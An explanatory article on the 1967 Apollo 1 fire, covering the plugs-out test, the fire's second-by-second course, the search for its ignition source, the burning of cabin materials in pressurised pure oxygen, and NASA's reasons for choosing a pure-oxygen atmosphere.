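# The Apollo 1 fire: a fatal ground test rated non-hazardous

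## What was being tested on 27 January 1967?

The Apollo 1 fire killed American astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee on the evening of 27 January 1967. They were lying in a sealed spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket at Cape Kennedy, Florida, rehearsing the launch of the first crewed Apollo flight, which NASA planned for 21 February. NASA had rated the rehearsal non-hazardous.

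In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out, and NASA took the end of 1969 as its deadline. By January 1967 its astronauts had flown in two smaller spacecraft, the one-seat Mercury and the two-seat Gemini. The first crewed Apollo flight was meant to test the new three-seat spacecraft in low Earth orbit for up to fourteen days, along with the launch crews and tracking stations that supported it. NASA designated the mission Apollo-Saturn 204, or AS-204. The crew called it Apollo 1, and NASA officially adopted that name after their deaths.

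### The crew and the spacecraft

NASA picked two experienced astronauts and one newcomer for the flight, according to *Moonport*, a NASA history of the Apollo launch facilities. Grissom, the command pilot, had flown the second American suborbital mission in July 1961 and the first crewed Gemini mission in March 1965. White, the senior pilot, had become the first American to walk in space in June 1965. Chaffee, the pilot, had never been in space and was the youngest American NASA had chosen to go there. In the cabin they lay on their backs side by side, with Grissom on the left, White in the centre and Chaffee on the right.

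The crew's cabin was the Command Module, a cone that held the controls, instruments and life-support equipment. The Service Module below it was a cylinder with the engines for changing course in space and most of the supplies. A tapered adapter, which would also house the lunar lander on later missions, joined the Service Module to the Saturn IB rocket. The launch escape system, a small rocket tower on top of the Command Module, could pull it clear if a launch went wrong.

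Spacecraft 012 was a Block I model, the first version of the Apollo design. Block I could not dock with a lunar lander, and NASA was reserving the redesigned Block II for the flights to the Moon.

North American Aviation (NAA), the contractor, built the spacecraft at Downey, California, and drafted its test procedures. NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center (MSC) in Houston managed the spacecraft. Kennedy Space Center (KSC) in Florida prepared it for flight and ran the tests there. NASA appointed a board of inquiry after the fire, and its *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (1967) traces how Spacecraft 012 passed between the three organisations. NAA began building it in August 1964 and finished assembling it in March 1966. In August 1966, after a joint review with NAA, NASA issued a certificate of flight worthiness with a list of unfinished items attached. The Command Module reached KSC on 26 August.

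### What a plugs-out test was for

A spacecraft on the launch pad draws electricity and other services from the ground through cables and hoses called umbilicals. At liftoff the umbilicals drop away and the spacecraft has to run by itself. Some faults, such as a surge when a connector pulls free, could appear only at that moment. In a plugs-out test, engineers therefore count down as if for a launch, disconnect the umbilicals at the simulated liftoff, and watch what the spacecraft does.

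The written procedure for the test of 27 January was Operational Checkout Procedure FO-K-0021-1, or OCP-0021 for short. It set three objectives:

1. To verify that the spacecraft and the rocket were compatible, and that the spacecraft's systems worked with all umbilicals and ground equipment disconnected.
2. To verify that disconnecting the umbilicals caused no electrical interference.
3. To verify, at the end of the test, the astronauts' procedure for getting out in an emergency without help.

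The third objective was not in NAA's outline of July 1966. The crew asked for it in September because they wanted the practice before a later test with a fuelled rocket.

The plan was for the spacecraft to switch from ground power to internal power ten minutes before the simulated liftoff (T-10 minutes). At T-0 the umbilicals would drop. A simulated flight would follow, with Houston monitoring the astronauts, and then the crew would open the hatch and climb out.

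The test was meant to be as close to flight as was practical, but much of it was still simulated. Panel 1, which reconstructed the state of the spacecraft, listed the substitutions in an appendix to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*. The fuel cells, which would make electricity from hydrogen and oxygen in space, were inactive because running them would have used up part of their working life. A rack of batteries outside the spacecraft replaced them. Electrical load boxes replaced the thruster valves, and shorting plugs kept the explosive devices from firing. The onboard tanks held no oxygen, so bottles on the ground supplied it. The spacecraft would not be fully disconnected even after the umbilicals dropped, because engineers had rigged a special connection to keep coolant circulating from outside.

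Panel 1 also found that no document fully defined the condition the spacecraft should be in for the test. OCP-0021 specified the test set-up and the positions of switches and valves, but neither it nor the engineering drawings defined the rest. The panel had to infer from the managers' decision to go ahead that they considered the spacecraft ready. Eighty engineering orders, the formal instructions for design changes, were still open on the day, and only twenty of them were meant to wait until after the test. In the panel's opinion, the missing definition had prevented a complete assessment of whether anything in the spacecraft's condition should have delayed the test. This criticism is more serious than the number of open orders, because unfinished work is normal in a new spacecraft a month before launch, and engineers can judge its importance only against a statement of what the test requires.

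### Where the test came in the sequence

Spacecraft 012 had already been through months of tests. KSC's engineers first tested it in an altitude chamber, a sealed room where pumps remove air to simulate high altitude. Because of breakdowns, this stage lasted from October to the end of December 1966. The first run with Grissom's crew, on 18 October, stopped at a simulated 13,000 feet when a transistor failed in an inverter, which converts direct current to alternating current. The crew completed the run the next day. A faulty oxygen regulator ended the backup crew's run on 21 October. The environmental control unit, which supplied and cooled the cabin and the suits, then went back to the factory twice, once for a design change and once for a leak.

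The backup crew finally completed the chamber tests on 29 and 30 December. NASA's Review Board called this last run very successful and recorded that the crew said they were satisfied with the spacecraft. The cabin was full of oxygen, as in the plugs-out test, but once the pumps had emptied the chamber, the cabin pressure was only about 5.5 pounds per square inch absolute (psia), compared with 14.7 psia for ordinary air at sea level.

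On 6 January 1967 technicians mounted the spacecraft on its rocket at Launch Complex 34. Engineers ran a plugs-in test on 25 and 26 January, with the umbilicals attached and the hatch open. Conditioned air blew into the cabin from the White Room, the small enclosure around the hatch at the top of the launch tower. For the plugs-out test on 27 January, they closed the hatch and replaced the air with oxygen, using a supply arrangement that was new to this pad. A Flight Readiness Test and the Countdown Demonstration were to follow. The launch crew would fill the rocket with propellant for the Countdown Demonstration, which NASA classed as hazardous.

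NAA and NASA worked through two drafts of the test procedure, OCP-0021, in the autumn and formally approved it on 13 December. A major revision came out at 5:30 p.m. on 26 January, the evening before the test. Four more pages followed at 10:00 a.m. on the day of the test, two hours after the spacecraft was powered up.

### The day up to the final hold

Engineers switched on the spacecraft's power at 7:55 a.m. Eastern Standard Time. By 8:00, according to NASA's *Chariots for Apollo* (1979), a history of the lunar spacecraft, a thousand men were checking systems in support of the three astronauts. At 9:30 the engineers tested the transfer from ground power to the batteries, which worked normally. Later in the morning they stopped the countdown for an hour because of trouble connecting an oxygen bottle to the Service Module.

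Grissom climbed in at 1:00 p.m. in a full pressure suit, followed by Chaffee and White. As soon as he connected his suit to the spacecraft's oxygen, he noticed an odour. *Moonport* reports that Clarence Chauvin, the NASA test conductor, remembered him calling it a "sour smell"; other accounts say sour milk or buttermilk. The suits' oxygen ran in a circuit separate from the cabin air, called the suit loop, so a contaminant there would have gone straight to the crew. Chauvin's team held the count at 1:20 while a support crew took a sample in an evacuated container. Later analysis found no connection between the odour and the fire.

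The countdown resumed at 2:42 p.m. Technicians fitted the inner hatch, and at 2:45 engineers began purging the cabin air with pure oxygen, which NASA's crews had breathed in Mercury and Gemini. The cabin pressure settled at about 16 psia, slightly above that of the outside air. During the purge and leak checks, other engineers tested the system that would warn the crew of a failing rocket. Two more hatches then went on over the first. The outermost would not latch because temporary test cables had pushed its surrounding cover out of shape, and the test continued with that hatch unlatched.

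By this time the communications had begun to fail. Grissom's microphone was stuck open, transmitting continuously, and he could not turn it off. The test crew noticed this at about 5:25 p.m., though recordings show that it had started between 3:57 and 5:18. At 5:40 the conductor held the count again. White unplugged his own communications cable and handed it to Grissom to test whether Grissom's cable was at fault, but the swap made no difference. During the swap, the ground lost a minute and a half of heart and breathing data from White, the only one of the three with sensors for them. Grissom went back to his own connection and a few minutes later replaced a cable, which did not fix the problem either.

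Then the ground stations began having trouble hearing one another as well as the crew. Grissom asked how they were going to reach the Moon if they could not talk between a few buildings. Around 6:04 p.m. the engineers partly solved the problem by moving everyone to a single voice channel, and they carried out a simulated firing of the Service Module's thrusters while they could still be heard. NASA's Review Board concluded that none of the communications faults appeared to have had a direct bearing on the fire. The faults did delay the test, which kept the crew waiting in the closed cabin.

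At 6:20 p.m. the launch team had finished every step of the countdown up to the change of power supply, and it held the count at T-10 minutes to wait for the voice links to improve. (The Board's narrative misprints this time once as 22:20 Greenwich Mean Time instead of 23:20.) The spacecraft was still on ground power with its umbilicals attached, so the test had not reached the disconnection that gave it its name or the practice exit at the end. Samuel Phillips, the head of the Apollo programme, did not know this when reporters asked him at a press conference the next morning which power supply had been in use. Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, corrected the point in a memorandum of 3 February.

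During the wait, at 6:22 p.m., engineers noticed that the spacecraft was using more oxygen than it should. They traced the loss to Grissom's open faceplate, which he closed. They asked the crew to try a different radio link, and each man could then make himself understood, although some difficulty remained. By 6:28 the team expected to resume the count at any moment. Sixteen people were standing by on the service tower, and none of them was working on the spacecraft or its ground equipment. Readings from the electrical and oxygen systems were normal, White's pulse was at its resting level, and the open microphone was picking up Grissom's steady breathing. The last routine conversation with the crew ended just after 6:30.

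## How did the fire start and run its course?

The crew's first call about a fire began at 6:31:04.7 p.m., after fifty seconds in which nobody in the cabin spoke over the radio. NASA's Review Board estimated that the cabin atmosphere was lethal by 6:31:30. (The Board's report gives times in Greenwich Mean Time, five hours ahead of Florida.) Most of the chronology comes from sensors on the spacecraft, which transmitted until 6:31:22.4.

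| Time (p.m.) | Seconds from first call | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6:30:14 | −51 | Last routine radio transmission ends |
| 6:30:54.8 | −10 | Electrical disturbance |
| 6:31:04.7 | 0 | First call about the fire |
| 6:31:08 to 6:31:11 | +4 to +6 | Cabin pressure begins to rise |
| 6:31:12 | +7 | Fire becomes intense and spreads from its origin |
| 6:31:16.8 | +12 | Second call begins |
| 6:31:19.4 | +15 | Cabin bursts |
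| 6:31:22.4 | +18 | All voice and data stop |
| 6:31:25 | +20 | Cabin pressure falls to that of the outside air |
| 6:31:30 | +25 | Atmosphere lethal |

### The last minute before the call

White had been lying at rest until 6:30:21, when his pulse and breathing quickened slightly. His electrocardiogram registered muscular activity at 6:30:30 and 6:30:39, but he was at rest again by 6:30:45. NASA's Review Board did not think these changes indicated alarm. Grissom was moving too, and until 6:30:58.6 his open microphone picked up brushing and tapping much like the sounds of his movements earlier in the test. The guidance system, which could detect the slight rocking of the spacecraft when a man shifted on his couch, registered more intense motion from 6:30:39 to 6:30:44. Oxygen flow to the suits also rose, probably because the suits leaked more in some positions than in others. These measurements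 could not establish what the men were doing, and the Board found no evidence that their movements were connected to the fire.

At 6:30:54.8, the voltage surged on AC Bus 2, one of the spacecraft's alternating-current supply lines. At the same moment a tracking beacon dropped out for 1.7 seconds and a radio transmitter for about a fiftieth of a second, and the readings from a hand controller flickered.

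NASA's investigators worked back from these symptoms to a cause. AC Bus 2 drew its power from an inverter, which was fed by a direct-current line called DC Bus B. If DC Bus B shorted or broke for an instant, the inverter's output would sag and then overshoot as it recovered. The voltage channel took only ten samples a second, so it could easily miss the sag and catch the overshoot. In tests, a power loss of a hundredth of a second knocked out a similar beacon, and its protective circuit then needed at least 1.7 seconds to recover. The Board concluded that a momentary short or interruption of DC Bus B was the most probable cause of the symptoms, and a brief electric arc would have had this effect. But the Board also noted that a fire already burning could have damaged a wire and produced the same disturbance, so the surge may have been a result of the fire rather than its start.

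### Three stages in half a minute

The Board appointed Panel 5, a group of engineers and fire specialists, to trace the fire's origin and spread. Both the Board and NASA's *Report of Panel 5* divide the fire into three stages.

The first stage lasted from ignition until the cabin burst. The fire began low on the left side, well below Grissom's couch. It grew slowly, either because it had little to burn at first or because the bare aluminium around it absorbed most of the heat. Panel 5 put the first significant rise in pressure at 6:31:08.4. The Board put it at about 6:31:11, six seconds after the first call (its text has 23:21:11, a misprint for 23:31:11). After this slow start, the flames ran along strips of Velcro and along the debris traps, nylon nets meant to keep dropped objects out of the equipment bays. The nylon sputtered as it burned and threw off molten drops that spread the fire.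 In nearly pure oxygen the flames were hot, bright and almost smokeless. They climbed the left wall and spread out under the ceiling, heating gas that had almost no way out.

The cabin's designers had allowed for an internal pressure about 13 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside. By 6:31:16 the pressure had passed the upper limits of the sensors, so investigators estimated the later values from the guidance equipment's response to pressure changes. The Board estimated that the cabin ruptured at 29 psia or more, and NASA's Panel 5 gave a range of 29 to perhaps 37.7. The panel calculated that three or four ounces of burning nylon, roughly 100 grams, would have been enough to raise the pressure that far if no heat had escaped. The cabin structure absorbed heat, so the real amount was substantially larger.

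The cabin split where the floor met the wall, on the far side from the fire's origin. In the second stage, the escaping gas pulled the flames sideways across the three couches towards the break and scattered burning nylon through the compartment. These five or six seconds were the most intense of the fire. Flames also spread through the break into the space between the cabin and its heat shield, where sensors recorded a steep rise in temperature at 6:31:20. From there they came out through access hatches and started fires on two levels of the service tower.

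By about 6:31:25 the cabin pressure had dropped to that of the outside air, and the fire was running out of oxygen. In this third stage, the lack of oxygen caused the flames to produce soot, heavy smoke and a great deal of carbon monoxide, and then put most of the fire out. But beside the Environmental Control Unit, on the left of the cabin, broken pipes kept feeding oxygen and coolant, a mixture of water and glycol, to a small, very hot fire that melted through the cabin floor. This late fire caused the investigators great difficulty because it burned close to where they believed the whole fire had started.

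### What the wreckage showed

Investigators photographed the spacecraft before disturbing anything, then took it apart. The cabin was so cramped that only two people at a time went in to remove components. To avoid treading on evidence, investigators hung a false floor of removable transparent squares from the couch fittings. They practised on another Command Module, Spacecraft 014, to work out how to remove some of the components. By 27 March, according to NASA, they had removed more than 1,000 items and taken about 5,000 photographs.

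The burn damage indicated that the fire had spread from left to right. On Grissom's couch, the flames had melted the left side of an aluminium handle, while a nylon button at its base was only slightly deformed. Three nylon helmet covers on the floor had burned more on the left than on the right. Grissom's suit was the most damaged and Chaffee's the least. Witnesses watching the hatch window on television had also seen the flames move in that direction. A fragment of Grissom's suit was found outside the pressure shell, five feet from the break. The Board inferred that fire had penetrated the suit before the cabin burst and that the outrushing gas had carried the fragment away.

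NASA's Panel 5 also closely examined the right front corner, because a battery there had a history of arcing to the structure. The nylon net there showed that the fire had started elsewhere. Much of the net had melted without burning up, which meant that it had caught fire late, when too little oxygen remained to consume it.

This evidence identifies the side of the cabin where the fire started more reliably than the exact spot. The damage was worst around the Environmental Control Unit, but the fire also burned longest there, and Panel 5 warned that later damage had probably masked some features of the early fire. Engineers found independent support when they lit a fire in the suspected area of a full-scale mock-up, and its pressure history closely matched that of Spacecraft 012. However, they had arranged for the mock-up to burst at the same time and place as the spacecraft, so the match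 is most informative about the seconds before the rupture.

### What the crew said

The two calls lasted 5.3 and 5.0 seconds, with 6.8 seconds of silence between them. NASA staff who knew the men's voices analysed the tapes, as did specialists at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

The first call begins with an exclamation that listeners heard as "Hey" or "Fire". Some attributed it to Grissom, and the laboratory analysis supported them. Some bumping noises follow, then a word that is probably "I've" or "We've", and then, quite clearly, "got a fire in the cockpit". Many listeners thought this was Chaffee, whose emergency task was to stay on his couch and keep up communications. The laboratory analysis tended to support them, but NASA's Review Board drew no firm conclusion.

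The second call is garbled throughout. Listeners made out what seemed to be three phrases, but they disagreed about the words. In one version, the crew are fighting a bad fire and want the hatch open; in another, they are burning up; in a third, one man is reporting the fire and getting out. The call ends with a cry of pain. Some listeners thought the speaker was Chaffee. It probably wasn't Grissom, because his open microphone seems to have gone dead by the end of the first call, and his communications cable was disconnected when rescuers reached the cabin.

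The Bell specialists cautioned that their methods could recover little from speech that listeners could not make out, and that an unclear recording would produce nearly as many interpretations as there were qualified listeners. Any clean transcript of the second call is therefore a guess. The Board used the tapes only to establish when the crew first reported the fire, and found nothing in them about its cause. According to NASA, members of a House subcommittee heard roughly the last six minutes of the recording at KSC on 21 April 1967, while Frank Borman, an astronaut who sat on the Board, explained the sounds.

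### The search for the source of ignition

No candidate for the fire's origin met Panel 5's high standard of proof. The panel required itself to identify what burned first and what ignited it, show that a fire starting there would account for the damage and the pressure record, and rule out every other combustible in the cabin.

NASA's Review Board ruled out static electricity, spontaneous combustion, heat from machinery, impact from a struck object, and the heat that oxygen can generate as it flows through a valve, though Panel 5 called static electricity a remote possibility. The panel also considered an explosion in the canisters of lithium hydroxide that removed carbon dioxide from the crew's oxygen. Lithium hydroxide can produce hydrogen if it meets liquid water and aluminium, but the canisters kept the pellets away from the metal, and the gas was too warm for water to condense. The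 panel searched for signs of sabotage and found none. Grissom's microphone circuit had been faulty for more than an hour, but it could not carry enough current to start a fire.

That left the power wiring, which ran through every major region of the cabin. Investigators examined each piece of electrical equipment and concluded that none had started the fire. An overheated wire also seemed unlikely, because circuit breakers and fuses gave adequate protection with a few exceptions, and the wires had Teflon insulation, which is very hard to burn. Earlier tests had shown that wires in a Teflon-insulated bundle could melt in pure oxygen at 5 psia without starting a sustained fire. However, the cabin pressure on 27 January was about three times as high, which weakens that evidence. The Board also could not completely rule out a few cases of shorted wiring.

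An electric arc was more plausible, because Teflon insulation is soft. Under steady pressure it creeps away from the point of contact, a process called cold flow, and rubbing wears it down. If a live wire lies against a metal edge long enough, the metal can reach the conductor. Current then jumps to the structure and throws off sparks. In tests in oxygen at 16.5 psia, such sparks ignited material several inches away, and no practical circuit breaker acts fast enough to prevent them. An arc can also put itself out by blowing away the molten metal at the point of contact, leaving a small pit and causing a very brief drop in voltage, like the one investigators inferred at 6:30:55.

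Pits in a wire did not prove that it had started the fire, because wires also arc during a fire once their insulation has burned off. Investigators had to work out whether the arcing or the fire came first. They examined the wiring at sevenfold magnification, and NASA's Panel 5 narrowed the list to ten possible ignition sources, some of which it could rule out. A cable for the crew's medical sensors had arced only weakly, and probably after the fire had stripped its insulation. Another cable belonged to a gas chromatograph, an instrument that was not on board for the test. The cable's loose end had acted as an aerial and picked up a disturbance at 6:30:50, but the state of the metal showed that an outside flame had heated the cable before it shorted.

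A wire beside a junction box was harder to dismiss. Its insulation had been cut before the arc occurred. Yet a nylon guard next to the arc had barely melted, and Panel 5 thought the flash had been too small to ignite it. If any dried coolant had been present, the flash could have lit it, and the flames could then have reached a large patch of Velcro above. The panel kept this wire on its list of possible causes. It is probably the one the Board meant when it wrote that only one pit seemed closely linked to the time of the fire, and that further investigation had made even that one improbable. The panel finally found that three arcs had everything needed to cause the disaster, but it could not choose between them.

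The Board focused on a small aluminium door in the Environmental Control Unit, in front of the lithium hydroxide canisters. A bundle of power wires passed under the door and over a bare steel pipe, with no guard against chafing. Opening or closing the door could rub its lower edge against the wires. Foam and nylon netting lay close by, and the pattern of damage made this the most likely region for the start of the fire. But the fire had destroyed both the cable and the inside edge of the door, so the Board could not check them for wear or pitting. To show the cable's route, it had to print a photograph of the cable in Spacecraft 014.

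Other live cables near the door had burned just as thoroughly. One of them supplied the unit's instruments from both DC Bus A and DC Bus B, so either bus could take over from the other. A short on DC Bus B would not have shown up in the instruments' readings. Spilled coolant was another possible contributor, because it dries to a residue that conducts electricity and burns. NASA's records list six coolant leaks or spills in Spacecraft 012, totaling 90 ounces, and only one was known to have wet any wiring. The Board found no substantial evidence that coolant had helped start the fire.

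The Board concluded that an electric arc, either under the door or elsewhere near the Environmental Control Unit, most probably started the fire, probably at the moment of the power interruption. It expected that nobody would ever identify the specific failure. The electrical record and the burn marks separately support an arc in this region, which makes the case for it fairly strong. There is much weaker evidence that the cable under the door was the source, because we know only that it was in the right place and could plausibly have arced.

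### Did Grissom scuff a wire?

John McCarthy, a director of research, engineering and testing at NAA, suggested another explanation, that Grissom had accidentally scuffed a wire's insulation while moving about the cabin. According to *Moonport*, the Review Board ignored this hypothesis and a congressional committee vehemently rejected it. Borman, the first astronaut to enter the burnt spacecraft, testified that investigators had found no evidence that "Gus, or any of the crew members kicked the wire".

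McCarthy's theory had some circumstantial support. Grissom was moving in the half-minute before the electrical disturbance, and the fire probably began on his side of the cabin. But White had been moving too, and similar sounds from Grissom's microphone earlier in the test had been harmless. Borman's testimony means that McCarthy had no physical evidence for his claim, which would have shifted attention from his company's wiring to a dead astronaut. The testimony does not rule out that someone touched a wire, because the fire had destroyed the cable that the Board most suspected.

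*Moonport* adds that many people at KSC continued to believe that a scuffed wire started the fire, though they disagreed about what had scuffed it. The door could have damaged the wire over months of use, without any movement by the crew that day. Even if Grissom did touch the wire, the designers should have expected a man in a bulky suit to move after lying in a small cabin for more than five hours.

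## Why did it burn so fast, and why was the cabin full of oxygen?

The cabin burst about fifteen seconds after the crew's first call because nylon and other plastics were burning in nearly pure oxygen at above atmospheric pressure. NASA had good reasons to use pure oxygen in orbit, but the case for using it on the ground was much weaker because the oxygen had to be about three times as dense there.

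### Oxygen, nitrogen and flame

Air is about 21 per cent oxygen. Each gas in a mixture contributes to the total pressure in proportion to its share, so the oxygen in sea-level air exerts 0.21 × 14.7 psia, or about 3.1 psia. An Apollo cabin in flight held about 5 psia of almost pure oxygen. For the plugs-out test, the findings in NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board to the Administrator* (1967) give the oxygen pressure as 16.7 psia, slightly above the cabin's settled pressure after the purge. That is 5.4 times the oxygen pressure in air and 3.3 times the pressure in flight.

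| Atmosphere | Total pressure (psia) | Oxygen pressure (psia) | Oxygen per cubic metre (kg) | Nylon this oxygen could burn (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level air | 14.7 | 3.1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Cabin in flight | 5 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Plugs-out test | 16.7 | 16.7 | 1.49 | 0.64 |

The last two columns assume a temperature of 25°C. Nylon needs about 2.3 grams of oxygen per gram to burn completely. Fires usually go out before they have used all the oxygen, so the final column gives upper limits. Even so, one cubic metre of the cabin's atmosphere held several times the oxygen needed to burn the 100 grams of nylon that could, in theory, have burst the cabin. The fire could not run short of oxygen until the cabin split and let the gas out.

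The missing nitrogen mattered as much as the extra oxygen. Air contains nearly four molecules of nitrogen for each molecule of oxygen. The nitrogen doesn't contribute to the burning, but it absorbs heat and keeps the flame cooler. Without it, the flame is hotter and ignites nearby fuel sooner. Some materials that go out by themselves in air burn steadily in oxygen. Higher pressure also speeds burning, because denser gas brings more oxygen to the fuel's surface every second. A cabin in flight also had no nitrogen, but its oxygen pressure was only 1.6 times that in air. The crew on the pad didn't have the protection of that lower pressure.

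Oxygen also makes fires easier to start. In pure oxygen at atmospheric pressure, a static spark of about 0.002 millijoules can ignite some fuel vapours, according to a test report that NASA printed in an appendix to the Board's findings. In air, such vapours typically need about a hundred times as much energy. Engineers at KSC ran the test to find out whether unplugging a live connector could have ignited a flammable vapour, because Grissom had disconnected his communications cable at around the time of the fire. They soaked similar cables in oxygen at about 16.4 psia for six hours, then repeatedly unplugged and reconnected them in oxygen containing up to 12.5 per cent of methyl ethyl ketone, a solvent.

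Even when engineers reproduced the short circuits that investigators had found in Grissom's harness, nothing ignited and nobody saw a spark. These circuits carried at most about 60 milliamperes and stored too little energy to ignite even that mixture. The power wiring could deliver far more current. When investigators struck a direct-current arc for another experiment, the short-circuit current exceeded 200 amperes.

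A fast fire in a sealed cabin also raises the pressure quickly, because the pressure of a gas in a fixed volume is proportional to its absolute temperature. If heating alone had raised the cabin pressure from 16.7 psia to 29 psia, the Board's minimum estimate of the pressure at which the cabin ruptured, the gas would have reached an average of about 240°C. The true average was probably somewhat lower, because burning nylon produces more molecules of gas than it consumes.

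### What there was to burn

NASA's Review Board found many types of combustible material close to possible ignition sources. The debris traps were made of Raschel net, a knitted open mesh. Oxygen can reach every thread of such a net from all sides, and each thread is thin enough to heat up almost at once. Velcro has the same weakness because its hooks and loops are fine nylon fibres, and so does foam, which is full of gas. The solid nylon button on Grissom's couch barely deformed, but the same weight of nylon is much more hazardous in thin strands, and the cabin had such strands along the route the flames took.

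The coolant was a less obvious fuel. It was 62.5 per cent ethylene glycol and 35.7 per cent water, with 1.8 per cent stabiliser and corrosion inhibitor, and as a liquid it did not burn readily. When it leaked, however, the water evaporated faster than the glycol, and two combustible salts in the inhibitor did not evaporate. The inhibitor also attracts moisture and conducts electricity, so the residue stayed damp, corroded metal and could carry current between exposed wires. As the current flowed, tiny metal branches grew through the residue and made it conduct better. The Board reported laboratory tests in which coolant on damaged wiring provided both the fuel and the means of ignition.

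Coolant leaks were common. Technicians working inside the cabin bumped the aluminium coolant pipes or used them as handholds, and the soldered joints had too little spare strength to withstand this. NAA replied that the joints could take twenty times their normal working pressure, but conceded that outside stresses could make them creep and leak. It also objected to the Board calling the leaks a chronic problem. Floyd Thompson, the Board's chairman, answered that investigators had counted 35 leaks on Block I spacecraft, totalling about 320 ounces. In a letter that NASA printed with NAA's comments, he added that a later analysis had found strong evidence of another leak, of 50 cubic centimetres, about two hours before the fire.

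Spacecraft 012 also had a leak that nobody could trace. On 29 November 1966, engineers noticed a few drops of coolant on the cabin floor beneath the newly installed Environmental Control Unit. They searched for three days and then sent the unit back to the factory, where extensive tests found nothing wrong. When technicians serviced the returned unit, drops appeared again in the same place. According to NASA's account of the spacecraft's history, they appeared there only during servicing. The engineers assumed that the seals leaked only after long exposure to the vacuum that servicing required, and they went on with the tests.

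The coolant was a serious hazard, but it is unlikely to explain why the fire spread so fast. The netting and Velcro can account for the early spread without it.

### How the materials passed their tests

NAA had tested the cabin's materials for flammability, and described the tests in a memorandum to a House subcommittee after the accident. For Mercury and Gemini, engineers had tested nonmetallic materials for toxicity and for the vapours they gave off, but not for ignition by a spark. In 1963 NAA drew up a stricter rule and reviewed it with NASA. The rule required that a material not ignite below 400°F (about 200°C) when sparks struck it in pure oxygen at 14.7 psia.

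The company sorted candidate materials by function and chemistry and tested 178 samples, chosen as the worst cases. It rejected 22 of them, along with others of the same chemical types, and used the results to judge the roughly 1,800 organic materials in the spacecraft. It still used some materials that did not meet the rule, provided that the quantity or exposed surface was small and that the material was either not next to an ignition source or shielded from it.

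NAA took some account of conditions on the pad, testing materials at a pressure only about 12 per cent below that in the plugs-out test. But it measured how easily a material catches fire, which is a poor guide to how fast the material burns once something else has lit it. It also judged each material by itself. NAA later admitted that neither it nor NASA had fully understood the need to consider all the combustibles together, in the positions they would occupy and in the cabin's atmosphere.

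A small piece of nylon far from any wire is safe only if nothing flammable connects the two, and a net along the equipment bays connects them. Each exemption could therefore be reasonable by itself and still help a fire spread.

NASA's Review Board found that NAA and MSC had different specifications for which flammable materials could go into the cabin and where. On 26 January 1967, the day before the fire, managers from NASA headquarters, MSC and KSC met in Florida to discuss how to improve spacecraft checkout. Among other actions, they agreed that MSC would review the two sets of requirements for nonmetallic materials in the crew compartment, update them and make sure they were compatible.

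### Why safety at 5 psia proved little

NAA's designers chose Teflon insulation for the wiring because, in a series of tests, it was the least likely to burn when a short circuit overheated it. In the tests at 5 psia, Teflon-insulated wires melted without starting a sustained fire. Those results were relevant to a cabin in orbit but not to one on the pad.

The tests also covered a different failure, in which too much current heated an intact wire. They did not show what would happen if a metal edge wore through the insulation and the exposed wire threw sparks into a nylon net. Teflon's fire resistance was of little help there, because the sparks could ignite the net without the insulation burning. Someone who knew only that the wiring had passed a severe fire test could easily have missed this risk.

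The altitude-chamber runs were no better evidence that the pad test was safe. They too had taken place largely at low pressure. Nothing had ignited in those few runs, and nobody had deliberately started a fire, so they didn't show what a fire would do.

After the accident, engineers under Max Faget, MSC's director of engineering and development and a member of the Review Board, burned materials in pure oxygen at one-third of the pad pressure to simulate orbit. NASA's history of the spacecraft reports that they found a fire would spread more slowly in space than on the ground, with the fans off and nothing else to spread the flames. They concluded that a cabin they could make safe under the harsher conditions on the ground would also be safe in flight.

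Apart from the pressure, the way hot gas moves gives this inference some support. On the ground, hot gas rises and fresh oxygen flows in beneath it, which is why the flames in Spacecraft 012 climbed the wall. In weightlessness the gas does not rise, and without fans a flame tends to stay surrounded by its own exhaust. A cabin fire was therefore more dangerous on the pad, even though the crew were a few feet from open air.

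### The fire in the mock-up

The most direct evidence that the cabin's contents could burn as they did came from a fire in a full-scale mock-up. MSC engineers, testing for the Board, used a boilerplate, a plain structural model of the Command Module. They arranged combustibles in it as they had been in Spacecraft 012 and started the fire with a hot wire. The fire lasted about as long as the original, and its pressure history closely matched that of the accident.

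The experiment showed that the cabin's ordinary furnishings, once alight, were enough to reproduce the disaster without an explosion or an unknown accelerant. It could not identify what had ignited the spacecraft, because it started the fire with a hot wire rather than an electric arc.

NASA's Review Board concluded that full-scale tests could give a realistic measure of fire risk and that laboratory tests on small samples could be misleading. Small samples don't reproduce the way the fire spread. A strip of Velcro burning alone on a bench loses its heat to the room and has nothing else to ignite.

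NAA agreed that full-scale fires were essential, but recommended also testing components and subsystems, arranged as they would be in the spacecraft and in each atmosphere they would meet on the ground and in flight. This is sensible, because one large fire shows that a cabin is dangerous but not which material to remove first. Thompson wrote that MSC's new flammability tests had greatly helped the Board with its recommendations and gave NASA a valid basis for choosing materials. Yet the equipment for a full-scale test, which was a metal shell, the cabin's furnishings and a hot wire, had been available before the accident.

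### Why NASA used pure oxygen

Pure oxygen appealed mainly because it saved weight. People can live on about 3 psia of oxygen, and in space the cabin wall must hold the full pressure of the gas inside. With 5 psia of oxygen, the wall carries about a third of the load that sea-level air would put on it. The Command Module's designers built the cabin for this lower load. A pressure chart in NASA's report gives the cabin's ultimate design strength as 12.9 psi above the outside pressure, less than the 14.7 psi that sea-level air would have exerted in a vacuum. To use ordinary air in orbit, NASA would have needed a stronger, heavier cabin and a supply of nitrogen.

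A single gas was also simpler to control. In a pure-oxygen cabin, the pressure gauge effectively measures oxygen, and a valve that holds the pressure steady also maintains the oxygen supply. With two gases, a faulty valve could let nitrogen replace the oxygen that the astronauts used up, and the total pressure would look normal while they lost consciousness. To prevent this, a spacecraft needs sensors that distinguish the two gases and controls that respond to them reliably.

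NASA also chose pure oxygen to reduce the risk of decompression sickness, or the bends. At sea level, nitrogen from the air dissolves in the blood and tissues, and it can form harmful bubbles if the surrounding pressure falls quickly. Breathing pure oxygen before launch flushes most of the nitrogen out of the crew's bodies, and a cabin without nitrogen keeps them from absorbing more. This matters if the cabin later leaks and the crew have to depend on suits at a still lower pressure.

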